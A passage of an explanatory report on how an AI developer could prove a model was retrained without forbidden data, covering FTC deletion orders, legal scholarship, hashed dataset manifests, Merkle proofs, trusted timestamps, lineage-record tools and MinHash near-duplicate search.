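# Proving that an AI model was retrained without forbidden data: dataset manifests, training logs and repeated runs

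## What must a developer prove to show that a model was retrained cleanly?

Clean retraining means training a new AI model without using a given set of forbidden data or anything derived from it. A company may need to do this if it built a model partly on material it had no right to use, such as pirated books, or photographs that users uploaded under a false promise. A court or regulator may then order the company to stop using the model. To offer a replacement, the company has to persuade someone that the new model is free of the forbidden material, and inspecting the finished model will rarely settle the matter. Most of the evidence has to come from lists of the training files, notes on their origin, logs of the computation, and possibly an outsider's repeat of some of that computation.

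The developer is the company that trained the model. Tainted data is the material the developer may not build on. A verifier is anyone who checks the developer's proof, such as a court's expert, a monitor or an expert for the opposing party.

A hypothetical developer sells access to a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training data included 200,000 books that the developer had downloaded from a pirate site, and a court has ordered it to replace the model with one trained without them. *The Deletion Remedy*, by the legal scholar Wilf-Townsend (2025), cites an estimate that 40 million books hold about 4.8 trillion tokens, or 120,000 tokens a book. On that estimate, the forbidden books contain 24 billion tokens, or 0.16 per cent of the training data.

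### How data ends up in the weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and together they determine what output follows from a given input. The developer starts by filling them with random values. A program then cuts the training text into sequences, shuffles them and runs them through the model in batches. For each batch the program measures how badly the model predicted each next token, and it works out, for every weight, how a small change would affect the error. The resulting list of 70 billion numbers is the gradient. The program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and goes on to the next batch. In its simplest form, one such step is

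$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, g(w_t, B_t)$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights before step $t$, $B_t$ for the batch, $g$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. Real training programs refine this rule, mostly by keeping running averages of past gradients, but the logic is the same. If the invented developer uses batches of 15 million tokens, its run takes a million steps.

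Besides the data, the developer chooses the settings (the learning rate, the batch size, the shape of the model) and a random seed, the number from which the computer generates its random values. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the shuffled text. The program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that training can resume from there after a crash.

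Deleting the 200,000 files now would not change the model's weights. Each book slightly shifted a vast number of weights in the steps where its text came up, so no particular group of weights contains a particular book. The developer can't simply subtract those shifts either. In the formula, the gradient depends on $w_t$, so the program calculated every later gradient using weights that the book had already changed. Going back to an earlier checkpoint doesn't solve the problem. With well-shuffled text, an average batch in the example contains 24,000 tokens from the forbidden books, so even a checkpoint saved after the first few steps will have been trained on some of them.

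Sometimes the influence is obvious. Wilf-Townsend cites work in which Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 verbatim training examples from ChatGPT. More often the influence is diffuse, such as a slightly better grasp of narrative or of some period's vocabulary, and nobody can identify it. "Machine unlearning" methods alter a trained model to remove the effect of chosen data, but Wilf-Townsend surveyed these methods and found that they remove information imperfectly and tend to damage the model's performance. Retraining from fresh random weights without the books avoids these problems but is expensive. The same article gives estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023.

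### Where the demand comes from

The legal demand began with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In 2019 it acted against Cambridge Analytica, a firm that had harvested Facebook users' data to target political and commercial advertising. The FTC's *Final Order* required the firm to destroy the data and everything it had built on it, including "any algorithms or equations" that came "in whole or in part" from the data. In 2021 the FTC acted against Everalbum, which had trained face recognition software on photographs from its storage app. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" its users' biometric information.

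The Everalbum wording covers models and algorithms, while the Cambridge Analytica wording covers "any information or work product", which is broad enough to include text generated by a tainted model. A separate clause barred Cambridge Analytica from receiving any benefit from such information. A developer bound by the Cambridge Analytica wording would have trouble defending a new model trained on the old model's output, even if none of the original files were used. Under the Everalbum wording, the developer could at least argue that the new model was allowed.

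Both formulas include the phrase "in whole or in part", and neither sets a minimum. Wilf-Townsend calls the result a "no bad bytes" rule. It would cover the invented developer's model, whose 200,000 forbidden books made up 0.16 per cent of its training data, and would still cover it if there had been only one. It would also cover the replacement model if a single listed book got back into its training data.

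These orders required little proof by that standard. Cambridge Analytica had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had deleted everything. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its models and confirm this in the same way. It also had to keep all records needed to demonstrate compliance and hand over records within ten days of a written request, so the FTC could have looked further. But the FTC did not specify which records would show that a model was not derived from a tainted one. Such limited proof is perhaps tolerable for a deletion, since a company officer can know whether someone erased a file. No one has read all the text in a training set of 15 trillion tokens, so an officer who swears that it contains none of 200,000 books lacks that direct knowledge.

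Similar wording appeared in later orders against Weight Watchers, the school software company Edmodo, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and others. But the camera maker Ring, as Wilf-Townsend recounts, had to delete affected models unless deletion was "technically infeasible". A 2023 order against Amazon, over children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices, let the company keep its existing models but forbade it to use deleted recordings to create or improve models afterwards. Of these orders, Amazon's is closest to the problem of clean retraining, because Amazon can comply only by keeping particular data out of future training.

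### Deletion, retraining and what scholars make of them

Wilf-Townsend objects to deleting large general models, but not to deletion where the tainted data accounts for most of a model's value, as it probably did at Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum. Officials have justified deletion as disgorgement, the remedy that strips wrongdoers of their gains, but disgorgement covers only the profit attributable to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend calculates that Shakespeare's complete works make up about 0.000009 per cent of GPT-4's reported training data. If using them had been unlawful, destroying the whole model would take away far more than its maker gained from them.

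The article therefore proposes that courts first ask how much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data. They would then weigh the developer's culpability, the hardship to each side and to the public (including the cost of retraining), and whether a milder remedy would be enough. Wilf-Townsend compares the developer to a landowner who unknowingly builds slightly over a neighbour's boundary. Courts usually refuse to order demolition when the intrusion is small and removal is costly. The comparison fits a developer who bought a dataset on a supplier's assurance that it was lawful, but it fits the hypothetical developer poorly, because a company that downloads 200,000 books from a pirate site can hardly claim it didn't know they belonged to others.

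Margot Kaminski, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, saw a drawback in this test. Deletion was attractive partly because nobody had to put a price on a privacy harm or on the data, and a test based on the data's share of the model's value brings that problem back.

Kaminski's review also covers work by Christina Lee of George Washington University, who argues that regulators have been using one name for two remedies. The first addresses how a company made the model, especially its use of unlawful training data. The second resembles a product recall and addresses harm the model does in use. Clean retraining solves only the first kind of problem. A face recognition system that misidentifies shoppers may keep doing so even if all its training photographs were lawful.

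Lee (2025) also argues, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, that to take away a wrongdoer's gain, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the wrongdoing, and that deletion orders assume there would have been no model. Lee accepts this assumption where most of the data, or most of the model's value, is tainted, but not as a universal rule. For the invented developer, the more natural comparison is with the model it would have built from the other 99.84 per cent of its text. Clean retraining produces roughly that model, so it leaves the developer with what it could have had lawfully, less the cost of the second run.

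Both sides in a settlement also have a financial stake in the standard of proof. Wilf-Townsend notes that a private plaintiff holding a deletion order can sell it back to the defendant for a very high share of the model's value. A developer able to retrain need not pay much more than the cost of a new run and the business lost in the meantime, but only if it can prove that the new model is clean.

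### No court has tested the proof

By 2026 the FTC seemed to be losing interest in deletion, although one commissioner's remark and a couple of settlements do not establish a policy. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported that Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference on 30 March that such measures "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though all options remained available. They added that the agency's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney had not required data deletion.

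On the day Meador spoke, the agency announced a settlement over the dating site OkCupid, which had given nearly three million user photographs to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014. The settlement did not require anyone to delete anything. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), filed for the court's approval, forbids OkCupid's owners from misrepresenting their privacy practices but contains no deletion clause, and Clarifai is not a defendant. Press accounts differ on whether deletion was required, probably because of what Clarifai did next. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026), the company certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photographs, and on 16 April it told the office of Representative Lori Trahan that it had deleted any models trained on them. That statement to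 Trahan's office is the only public evidence that the models were deleted.

Private litigants have also sought this remedy. The New York Times, in its copyright suit against OpenAI, has asked for the destruction of all models that incorporate its articles. US copyright law permits a court to order the destruction of items that can be used to make infringing copies, but Wilf-Townsend stresses that it does not require the court to do so. The music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics have asked for less. They told the court they were not asking it "to have to retrain existing models", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*. According to Chambers and Partners' guide *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), plaintiffs will probably find it easier to win narrow operational commitments or orders to preserve evidence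 than a broad ban on training.

The closest real case to the 200,000-book example is the authors' class action against Anthropic, which had downloaded hundreds of thousands of books from pirate libraries. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Courthouse News Service, reports that the company must destroy its original copies of the pirated works within 30 days of final judgment, but no reported term requires it to retrain a model.

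The most advanced US appeal on AI training did not address the question either. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the legal research company Ross had infringed Thomson Reuters' copyright by using its editorial summaries of court decisions to train a competing product. The decision in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, written by Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), depended on whether the summaries were original enough for protection and whether Ross's use was fair. It upheld a partial judgment, and the case is still unfinished. Ross is also defunct, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, so it has no product that needs a clean replacement.

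Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025 that no court had yet ruled on model deletion. As of December 2026, no US order or settlement on the public record appears to have required a developer to retrain a model without particular data, and no US court has decided what evidence would show that a developer had done so. Any standard of proof is therefore a proposal based on the wording of the orders, what the technology allows and how courts treat other kinds of records.

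### Four claims

"We retrained the model without the books" sounds like a single statement. It contains four, and a verifier needs different evidence for each:

1. The listed dataset contains no tainted data (the exclusion claim).
2. That dataset and nothing else produced these weights (the production claim).
3. Nothing upstream of the run was tainted (the upstream claim).
4. The model in service is the model so produced (the deployment claim).

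The exclusion claim is that the listed training data contains none of the forbidden material. The hypothetical developer can remove the folder of pirated books in an afternoon, but the same novels may remain elsewhere in its 15 trillion tokens, posted on a website, quoted at length in reviews or saved under a meaningless file name. How well a developer can search its own data is already disputed. Copyhype (2026) reported that in July 2026 a group of newspapers led by the New York Times asked a court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets.

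Even a clean list doesn't prove the production claim, because the model is a file of 70 billion numbers with no record of the data used to train it. The developer could hand over a list without the books and still train on the old collection. It would have a motive, since it presumably included the books because they made the model better. The words "and nothing else" also matter, because developers usually train in stages, first on a huge body of general text and then on smaller sets of examples that shape the model's behaviour. A list that covers only the first stage leaves out the data used later.

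The upstream claim concerns everything that existed before the run began. To save money, the developer might start from a checkpoint of the old model and continue training on clean text. Its data list and training log would be accurate, but every weight would still derive from a model trained on the forbidden books. The developer might also have the old model write training text for the new one, or use a filter trained on the books to select well-written web pages. It is unclear how far back the inquiry should go. The developer probably learned from its first run which learning rate works best, and a literal reading of the Cambridge Analytica order would cover that number, because it is information that originated "in part" from tainted data. A court would be unlikely to go that far, but the order's wording sets no obvious limit.

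The deployment claim connects the proof to the model customers use. A developer could train a clean model, let the verifier examine it, and keep serving the old one, which may be better. Customers see only the answers, so they could not easily tell. A mismatch between the examined file and the one on the servers would not prove cheating, because developers often compress a model before deploying it. The claim also covers only the developer's own servers. If the developer once published the old model's weights, thousands of other people might have copies, and Wilf-Townsend points out that court orders do not normally bind people who were never party to the case.

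## What do a hashed dataset manifest and a lineage record prove?

The exclusion claim, that the training data contains none of the forbidden books, is only as reliable as the list of data it refers to. If the developer can edit the list after every question, the verifier is always examining an outdated version. A manifest is a fixed list with an entry for every file or document in the dataset. Each entry includes a hash, a short code that a program computes from the file's contents.

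### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives an unrelated hash. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than hashes, but finding two by trial would take about $2^{128}$ attempts, and nobody has published such a pair. A verifier who keeps only the hash can therefore tell whether a file the developer hands over in 2029 is the one the developer listed in 2027.

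A hash doesn't identify whoever computed it, so the developer adds a digital signature. The developer holds two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. Software combines the private key with the manifest's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed this exact manifest. The manifest's contents may still be false, and so may the signing date, because the signer controls the clock that supplies it.

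A trusted timestamp supplies a more reliable date. The developer sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together. *RFC 3161* (Adams, 2001), the internet standard for this service, calls the result a "proof-of-existence", meaning that the data existed before a particular time, though it may be much older. The standard allows an organisation to run its own authority for internal purposes, but a developer that timestamps its own manifest provides no more evidence of the date than its own word.

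### One hash for a billion documents

The developer doesn't need a timestamp for each document. Gondrom (2007), in *RFC 4998*, a standard for long-term archives, describes how to cover a whole group of files with one. The method uses a Merkle tree, in which a program combines hashes in pairs until a single one, the root, remains. For four documents with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

$r = H(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4))$

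where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means writing one string after another. A change to any document changes the root, so a timestamp on the root covers them all.

To prove that the third document is on the list, the developer gives the verifier the document, $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$. The verifier hashes the document, combines the result with $h_4$, combines that with the other hash, and checks that the outcome matches the timestamped root. The proof needs two hashes for four documents, and one more each time the list doubles. For $2^{30}$ documents, a little over a billion, it needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes, while the full list of hashes would take up 34 gigabytes. The hypothetical developer's 15 trillion tokens might well come from 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, in which case the proof would need 34 hashes.

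### Proving that a document is absent

The hypothetical developer needs the opposite proof, that none of the 200,000 books is on the list. It can provide one if it sorts the hashes numerically before building the tree. The verifier computes the hash $x$ of a forbidden book, and the developer answers with two adjacent entries, $a$ and $b$, such that $a < x < b$, and a Merkle proof for each. The proofs also show the entries' positions, so the verifier can check that nothing lies between them, where $x$ would have to be on a sorted list. With a billion documents, each answer takes less than 2 kilobytes, so the answers for all 200,000 books would fit in 400 megabytes.

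The argument fails if the list is out of order, because $x$ could then be somewhere else. Somebody has to read all the hashes once to check the order, and anyone allowed to do that could search for the books directly. The tree is therefore most useful where one trusted expert checks the order confidentially and many rightsholders then submit queries.

Even a bare list of hashes reveals a good deal about a confidential dataset, because anyone who has a copy of a document can hash it and find the matching entry. The developer could prevent this by mixing a secret random number into each document before hashing it, but then the verifier could no longer compute $x$, and the proof of absence would stop working.

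A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only byte-for-byte copies. If someone adds a space to the end of a novel, the file gets a different hash and a different place in the order. The developer could then truthfully prove that the forbidden file is absent even though the novel is in the dataset. Converting between file formats causes the same problem even when the developer is honest. Pirate libraries largely distribute e-book files, which a training pipeline converts to plain text, so the hash of the downloaded file would be missing from the final manifest even if the dataset contained every word of the book. The verifier should at least run the forbidden books through the developer's own conversion software before hashing them. Finding near-duplicates, which have the same content with small differences, requires methods that compare the text itself.

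### What the manifest leaves open

A timestamped manifest proves that the listed files existed by a given date and haven't changed since. It doesn't prove that the list is complete, that its labels are accurate, or that the developer trained on those files. If the developer labels a pirated novel "public domain", for example, the hash shows only that the file is unchanged. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists the verification of training data as an unsolved problem.

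A dataset manifest is much stronger evidence if the developer commits to it before training, by publishing or depositing a hash that fixes the data at a date without revealing it. A developer that draws up the manifest after training already has the finished model, and may know which works the verifier will look for and which tests the verifier will run. It can remove awkward entries and try different versions until one passes. Before training, the developer has much less of this information, and to cheat it would have to plan from the start to record one dataset and train on another, then make every later log and checkpoint agree with the recorded one. Some verification schemes make this even harder by deriving the run's random seed from the dataset's hash.

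An early timestamp alone is not enough. The authority sees only a hash, so the developer could easily timestamp both an accurate list and a sanitised one on the same day and later produce whichever suited it. Agreeing on a single commitment in advance prevents this. The developer files one root with the court or monitor before the run begins, and no other root counts.

Honest developers also change their data during training. They may drop a source that turns out to be full of spam, or add more mathematics near the end. A workable order would let them file dated amendments, each before the affected part of the run. A verifier would have good reason to examine late amendments closely.

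### Signatures that have to hold for years

FTC consent orders usually last 20 years, so a manifest from 2027 may still be needed as evidence in the 2040s. Its signatures are probably the part most at risk.

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards (algorithms designed to resist quantum computers) issued by NIST, the US standards agency. They named no algorithms. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) notes that the government hasn't named any either, and that nobody has said whether the affected standards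 are just weaker than people thought or completely broken.

Specialists disagree about how much to infer from the official advice. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, reports that the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda took a National Security Agency advisory as a warning about 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for signatures. Hurst is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the alternatives. Google will make its Chrome browser reject certificate authorities' keys that use one such curve, P-256, from 15 March 2027. Google gave no explanation, according to CyberScoop's *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (2026).

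If the weaknesses did extend to an algorithm that timestamp authorities use, this kind of proof would be vulnerable to backdating. Someone able to forge an authority's signature could write a list in 2032 and give it a timestamp from 2027. The developer would have a motive to do this.

The hashes are probably safer than the signatures. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a draft NIST report, judge hash functions to be significantly less vulnerable to known quantum attacks than today's signatures, and NIST does not expect to have to replace them. That judgement predates the new findings, but both companies recommend moving to post-quantum standards, which replace signatures and key exchange and leave hash functions in place. If the hashes remain secure, a root hash that the developer filed in a court's docket in 2027 could still be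 dated even if every signature on it became worthless, because the court's records would establish when it arrived.

A developer can also renew a timestamp under IETF's *RFC 4998*. Before anyone can compromise the old mechanism, the developer obtains a new timestamp that covers both the data and the earlier timestamps. Suppose one authority signs the root in 2027 with an older algorithm, and a second authority signs the root and the first timestamp in 2028 with a post-quantum algorithm. In 2040, a verifier trusts only the second signature, which shows that the first timestamp existed in 2028. If nobody could forge signatures with the older algorithm in 2028, the first timestamp is genuine and the verifier can still accept the 2027 date.

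It is hard to know whether anybody could. Outsiders can't tell how long they have while a weakness remains secret, so it makes sense to renew early. Renewal takes little work, since one new timestamp on the root is enough. Replacing a weakened hash function would take much more. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the same standard, describes it as a separate and more complex procedure. The developer would have to hash every document again, about 60 terabytes of text in the example at four bytes a token, and could do so only if it still had the documents.

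New manifests can carry post-quantum signatures from the start. Moody and colleagues describe two standards for general use: ML-DSA, which relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions. A separate Anthropic paper reported theoretical weaknesses in ML-DSA, but NIST (2026) assessed the research and said it remained confident in its standards. A cautious developer could use a dual signature, which is made with two algorithms and is valid only if both parts pass verification, so a forger would have to break both algorithms.

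The rules should not prevent anyone from checking old signatures. NIST's "legacy use" category permits an outdated algorithm only for handling material already protected with it, such as verifying an existing signature. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the final version of NIST's report disallows the older public-key algorithms after 2035 and sets a 2031 milestone for post-quantum signatures in federal systems. CyberScoop reports that NIST now plans a faster timetable, so a developer choosing a signature for a 20-year record has little reason to rely on an older algorithm alone.

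### What a useful lineage record holds

A manifest describes the dataset once it is ready for training. A lineage record describes how the developer assembled that dataset, and lets a verifier test the labels.

For each source, the record should state where the material came from, who obtained it and when, and under what licence or contract. It should include a copy of the terms from that day, since websites change them, and the hashes of the raw files on arrival. For each processing step, it should identify the program, its version and settings, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. It should also give the number of items entering and leaving each step. If 20 billion web pages enter a spam filter and 12 billion leave, the developer should be able to account for the other eight billion.

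If a step used another AI model, for instance to pick out well-written pages, the record should identify that model and its training data, because the upstream claim covers them too. The last entry is the data mix, the proportion in which the run draws on each source. Developers often repeat material they consider good and use only part of the rest, so one run could train on a set of books four times while another run with the same manifest hardly uses them.

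A verifier can test much of the lineage record with little computation. Most filtering and conversion programs are deterministic, meaning they give the same result every time on the same machine and software. The verifier can pick a thousand raw files at random, run the recorded programs on them and compare the hashes of the results with the recorded hashes. A mismatch would show that the developer described a step wrongly.

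The test can't establish where the raw files came from. "Licensed from publisher X" is only the developer's claim until publisher X confirms it, preferably by signing the hashes of the files it delivered. The verifier can sometimes compare the developer's copy of a web page with a public archive such as Common Crawl, which keeps dated snapshots of the web, but a company's private crawl has no outside copy to compare it with.

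### Who vouches for the record

The existing tools differ in what they record, but who vouches for the entries matters more to a court. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) reviews several tools from software security, where companies have long wanted to know whether someone tampered with a program before it reached them, and proposes a new one developed at Intel. Two others come from outside software security. Croissant is a format for describing datasets from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, and Fairly Trained is a nonprofit that certifies AI companies' use of licensed data.

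| Tool | What it records | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Croissant | A dataset's files, structure and licence, with hashes for files | Whoever publishes the description |
| in-toto | Who carried out each step, and in what order | Whoever carried out the step, by signature |
| SLSA | How a build system produced a file, and from what | The operator of the build system |
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The hashes of a model's files | The signer, normally the developer |
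| AI bill of materials | The software and other components of a model | Whoever compiles it |
| Atlas | Inputs and outputs of each stage, and the state of the machine | Secure hardware and the operator of a shared log |
| Fairly Trained | Whether a company had the rights to its training data | The nonprofit, working from the company's submission |

With most of these, the hypothetical developer is vouching for itself, which still has some value. With in-toto, the owner of a project specifies in advance who may carry out each step, and the check fails if a step is missing or the wrong person signed it. A false record would then need the cooperation of particular employees, whom a lawyer could later question under oath. The experiment trackers that many developers already use, such as Weights & Biases, offer less protection, because their detailed logs of training runs typically carry no authentication,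 as Spoczynski and colleagues note. Model Signing is more useful for the deployment claim than for the exclusion claim, because it lets a verifier check that the file on a server is the file somebody examined.

Atlas, the most ambitious of the tools, hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage of the pipeline, and a protected area of the processor signs the result. Each record contains the hash of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its data. Atlas stores all the records in an append-only Merkle tree, which makes later deletions detectable.

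In preliminary tests, Atlas slowed training by less than 8 per cent. But those tests adapted existing models with about two billion parameters or fewer, while the model in the example has 70 billion. Spoczynski and colleagues also acknowledge gaps in support for GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in a large run. Atlas also depends on the accuracy of the information people enter. If the developer brings in a pirated book under a false label, Atlas will still produce an accurate history of the book from that point on.

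Fairly Trained does involve an outsider, but it judges whether a company has licensed its data or has some other right to use it. A court would want to know whether the developer left out 200,000 particular books, and a developer could leave them all out while still using plenty of other unlicensed text. The nonprofit also works from a written submission, so its certificate is weak evidence if the developer is prepared to lie.

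### Public summaries are too coarse

Two laws now require developers to publish summaries of their training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires a high-level summary of the datasets behind a generative AI system, including their sources or owners, whether they include copyrighted material, and the number of data points, which can be given as a general range. The EU's AI Act requires a summary that follows a template the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers must name the largest public datasets they used and, in most cases, the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by volume of content. They report the overall size of the data in broad bands.

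The hypothetical developer could fill in both summaries honestly before and after clean retraining, and its answers would barely change. With or without the 24 billion tokens of forbidden books, its text data would fall into the EU's highest band, above 10 trillion tokens. Both times, it would tell California that its data included copyrighted material, since most of the modern web is under copyright. The only revealing change would be that the pirate site no longer appeared in the list of sources, assuming the developer had disclosed it before. Neither summary has to include hashes or a list of individual works, so an author couldn't use either one to check whether a particular book was still in the data.

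## How can a developer show that particular works were left out when copies and near-copies exist?

A sorted manifest can prove that a particular file is absent from the training data. But a court order about books is likely to concern works rather than individual files, and one novel can exist in thousands of files, including other editions, bad scans and chapters on fan sites. Someone has to decide which of these count as copies before searching for them.

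### Which copies would an order cover?

An order might define the tainted data as the files the developer obtained unlawfully. The FTC's orders took roughly this approach, since they covered information collected from particular users. Under such an order, the developer could buy a novel it had once pirated and train on the new copy, provided the purchase made that use lawful. If an order instead listed the works, every copy would count as tainted, including copies the developer didn't know it had.

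No US court has decided how far such a list would extend. The answers below are inferences from general copyright principles and apply to an order that names the 200,000 books.

| What remains in the dataset | Would the order cover it? | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Another edition or file format | Yes | Near-duplicate search |
| A scan with misread words | Yes | Near-duplicate search, unless the scan is very bad |
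| Chapters that fans typed out and posted | Yes, as copies of part of the work | Near-duplicate search, passage by passage |
| A copy posted under a false open licence | Yes | Near-duplicate search |
| A quotation in a review | Unclear | Exact search for shared phrases |
| A translation | Probably only if the order mentions translations | Search by meaning |
| A summary | Probably not, unless it retells the book closely | Search by meaning, unreliably |

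A reviewer can usually quote a paragraph of a book without permission, but that doesn't settle whether a developer under an order to exclude the book may train on the review. If the order forbids any portion of the book, the developer has to remove every web page that repeats its famous opening line. A minimum length, such as 50 consecutive words, would avoid this. Translations are also difficult because US law gives the author control over them, but a foreign publisher may hold the rights to its own edition and may have licensed it to the developer.

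Falsely labelled copies are more a practical problem than a legal one. To avoid further trouble, a developer might replace the pirated books with openly licensed text that anyone may reuse. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) describe trying to build an eight-terabyte training set entirely from such text and public-domain works. They ran into "license laundering", where someone who doesn't own a work reposts it under an open licence. They left out several well-known sources, including the scholarly index OpenAlex, because they could not be confident that the licence information came from the copyright holder.

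The licence on a collection can also mislead. FineWeb, a widely used set of web pages, has an open licence, but it covers only the collection, and each page's author keeps the copyright. When Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl for pages with a Creative Commons marker, they got many false positives, such as pages where the marker applied to a single image. They then checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept only those where the licence covered everything. They warn that unsuitable material may still have got through, such as snippets of in-copyright books quoted in US government publications. Since even these checks can't rule out stray passages, the hypothetical developer can't rely on licence labels either and has to search the text.

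### The court needs a list it can enforce

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a federal court in California refused to grant a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, partly because its scope was unclear. The music publishers had asked the court to stop Anthropic using their lyrics in future training, but had not asked for retraining. *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*, from Music Business Worldwide, reports that the suit identified about 500 songs but the injunction could have covered "hundreds of thousands". TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* adds that it was unclear whether songs not yet written were included. Anthropic argued that excluding an undefined library of lyrics would be "virtually impossible".

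Judge Eumi Lee denied the publishers' request in March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Beats Publishers’ Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit* (2025) reports that the judge called its scope "elusive and poorly defined" and saw "no manageable process" for enforcing it. The judge also found that the publishers had failed to show irreparable harm. The order raised the possibility that they had not established ownership of all the works, according to Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*. But Farella Braun + Martel read the decision as an objection to vague terms and not to the technical difficulty of compliance, which suggests that a precise list might have fared better.

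The number of songs in dispute has varied widely since then. The publishers' motion for partial summary judgment concerns 499 songs. The court heard argument on 21 October 2026 but had not ruled when PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) appeared. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California has dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend their complaint.

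The invented case is easier in this respect because the 200,000 books came from one download, so the list has a fixed length and an end date. But the verifier also needs the text of each book to compare with the dataset, and the developer may no longer have it. The Anthropic book settlement, for instance, requires the company to destroy its pirated copies. A court that wants proof of exclusion should let an expert keep a sealed copy, or at least have the expert compute search fingerprints before the developer destroys the files.

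### How a near-duplicate search works

The standard search compares shingles, or n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. "The cat sat on the mat" contains four three-word shingles, from "the cat sat" to "on the mat". If the last word changes to "rug", three of the four stay the same.

The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either:

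$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$

The two sentences about the cat share three shingles out of five, so $J = 0.6$. Identical texts score 1, and texts with no shingle in common score 0.

Comparing 200,000 books with 15 billion documents one pair at a time would take $3 \times 10^{15}$ comparisons. A method called MinHash avoids most of them. A program hashes every shingle in a document and keeps only the smallest hash. Each distinct shingle across two documents has the same chance of producing the smallest hash overall. The documents have the same smallest hash only if that shingle is in both, so the probability of a match is exactly $J$. The program repeats this with 100 hash functions, which gives each document a signature of 100 numbers. At four bytes a number, the signatures for the whole example dataset take up 6 terabytes, a tenth the size of the text.

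The program then divides each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, here 20 bands of five, and looks for documents that agree on all the numbers in at least one band. One band matches with probability $J^r$, so the chance of finding a pair is

$P = 1 - (1 - J^r)^b$

With $r = 5$ and $b = 20$, the search finds 99.96 per cent of pairs at $J = 0.8$, about 47 per cent at $J = 0.5$ and 5 per cent at $J = 0.3$. The program can then compare the full texts of each pair it finds and discard pairs that matched by chance.

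Developers already have software that finds near-copies. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) lists GPT-3 and Gopher among the models whose developers used MinHash to remove repetition from their training data. Removing repetition means keeping one document from each group of near-copies, but a developer who wants to exclude a book has to remove the whole group.

### Settings that decide what the search misses

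A verifier should check the shingle length because it strongly affects whether the search finds near-copies. Suppose a scanner has misread one word in 20, spread evenly through a book. A five-word shingle contains no errors with probability $0.95^5$, or 77 per cent, which makes the similarity between the scan and a clean copy about 0.63. The search described above finds the scan 88 per cent of the time. With 13-word shingles, only 51 per cent contain no errors, the similarity falls to about 0.35, and the search finds the scan 9 per cent of the time. Both lengths are reasonable for removing repetition, and a developer could truthfully say it had run a standard near-duplicate search with either.

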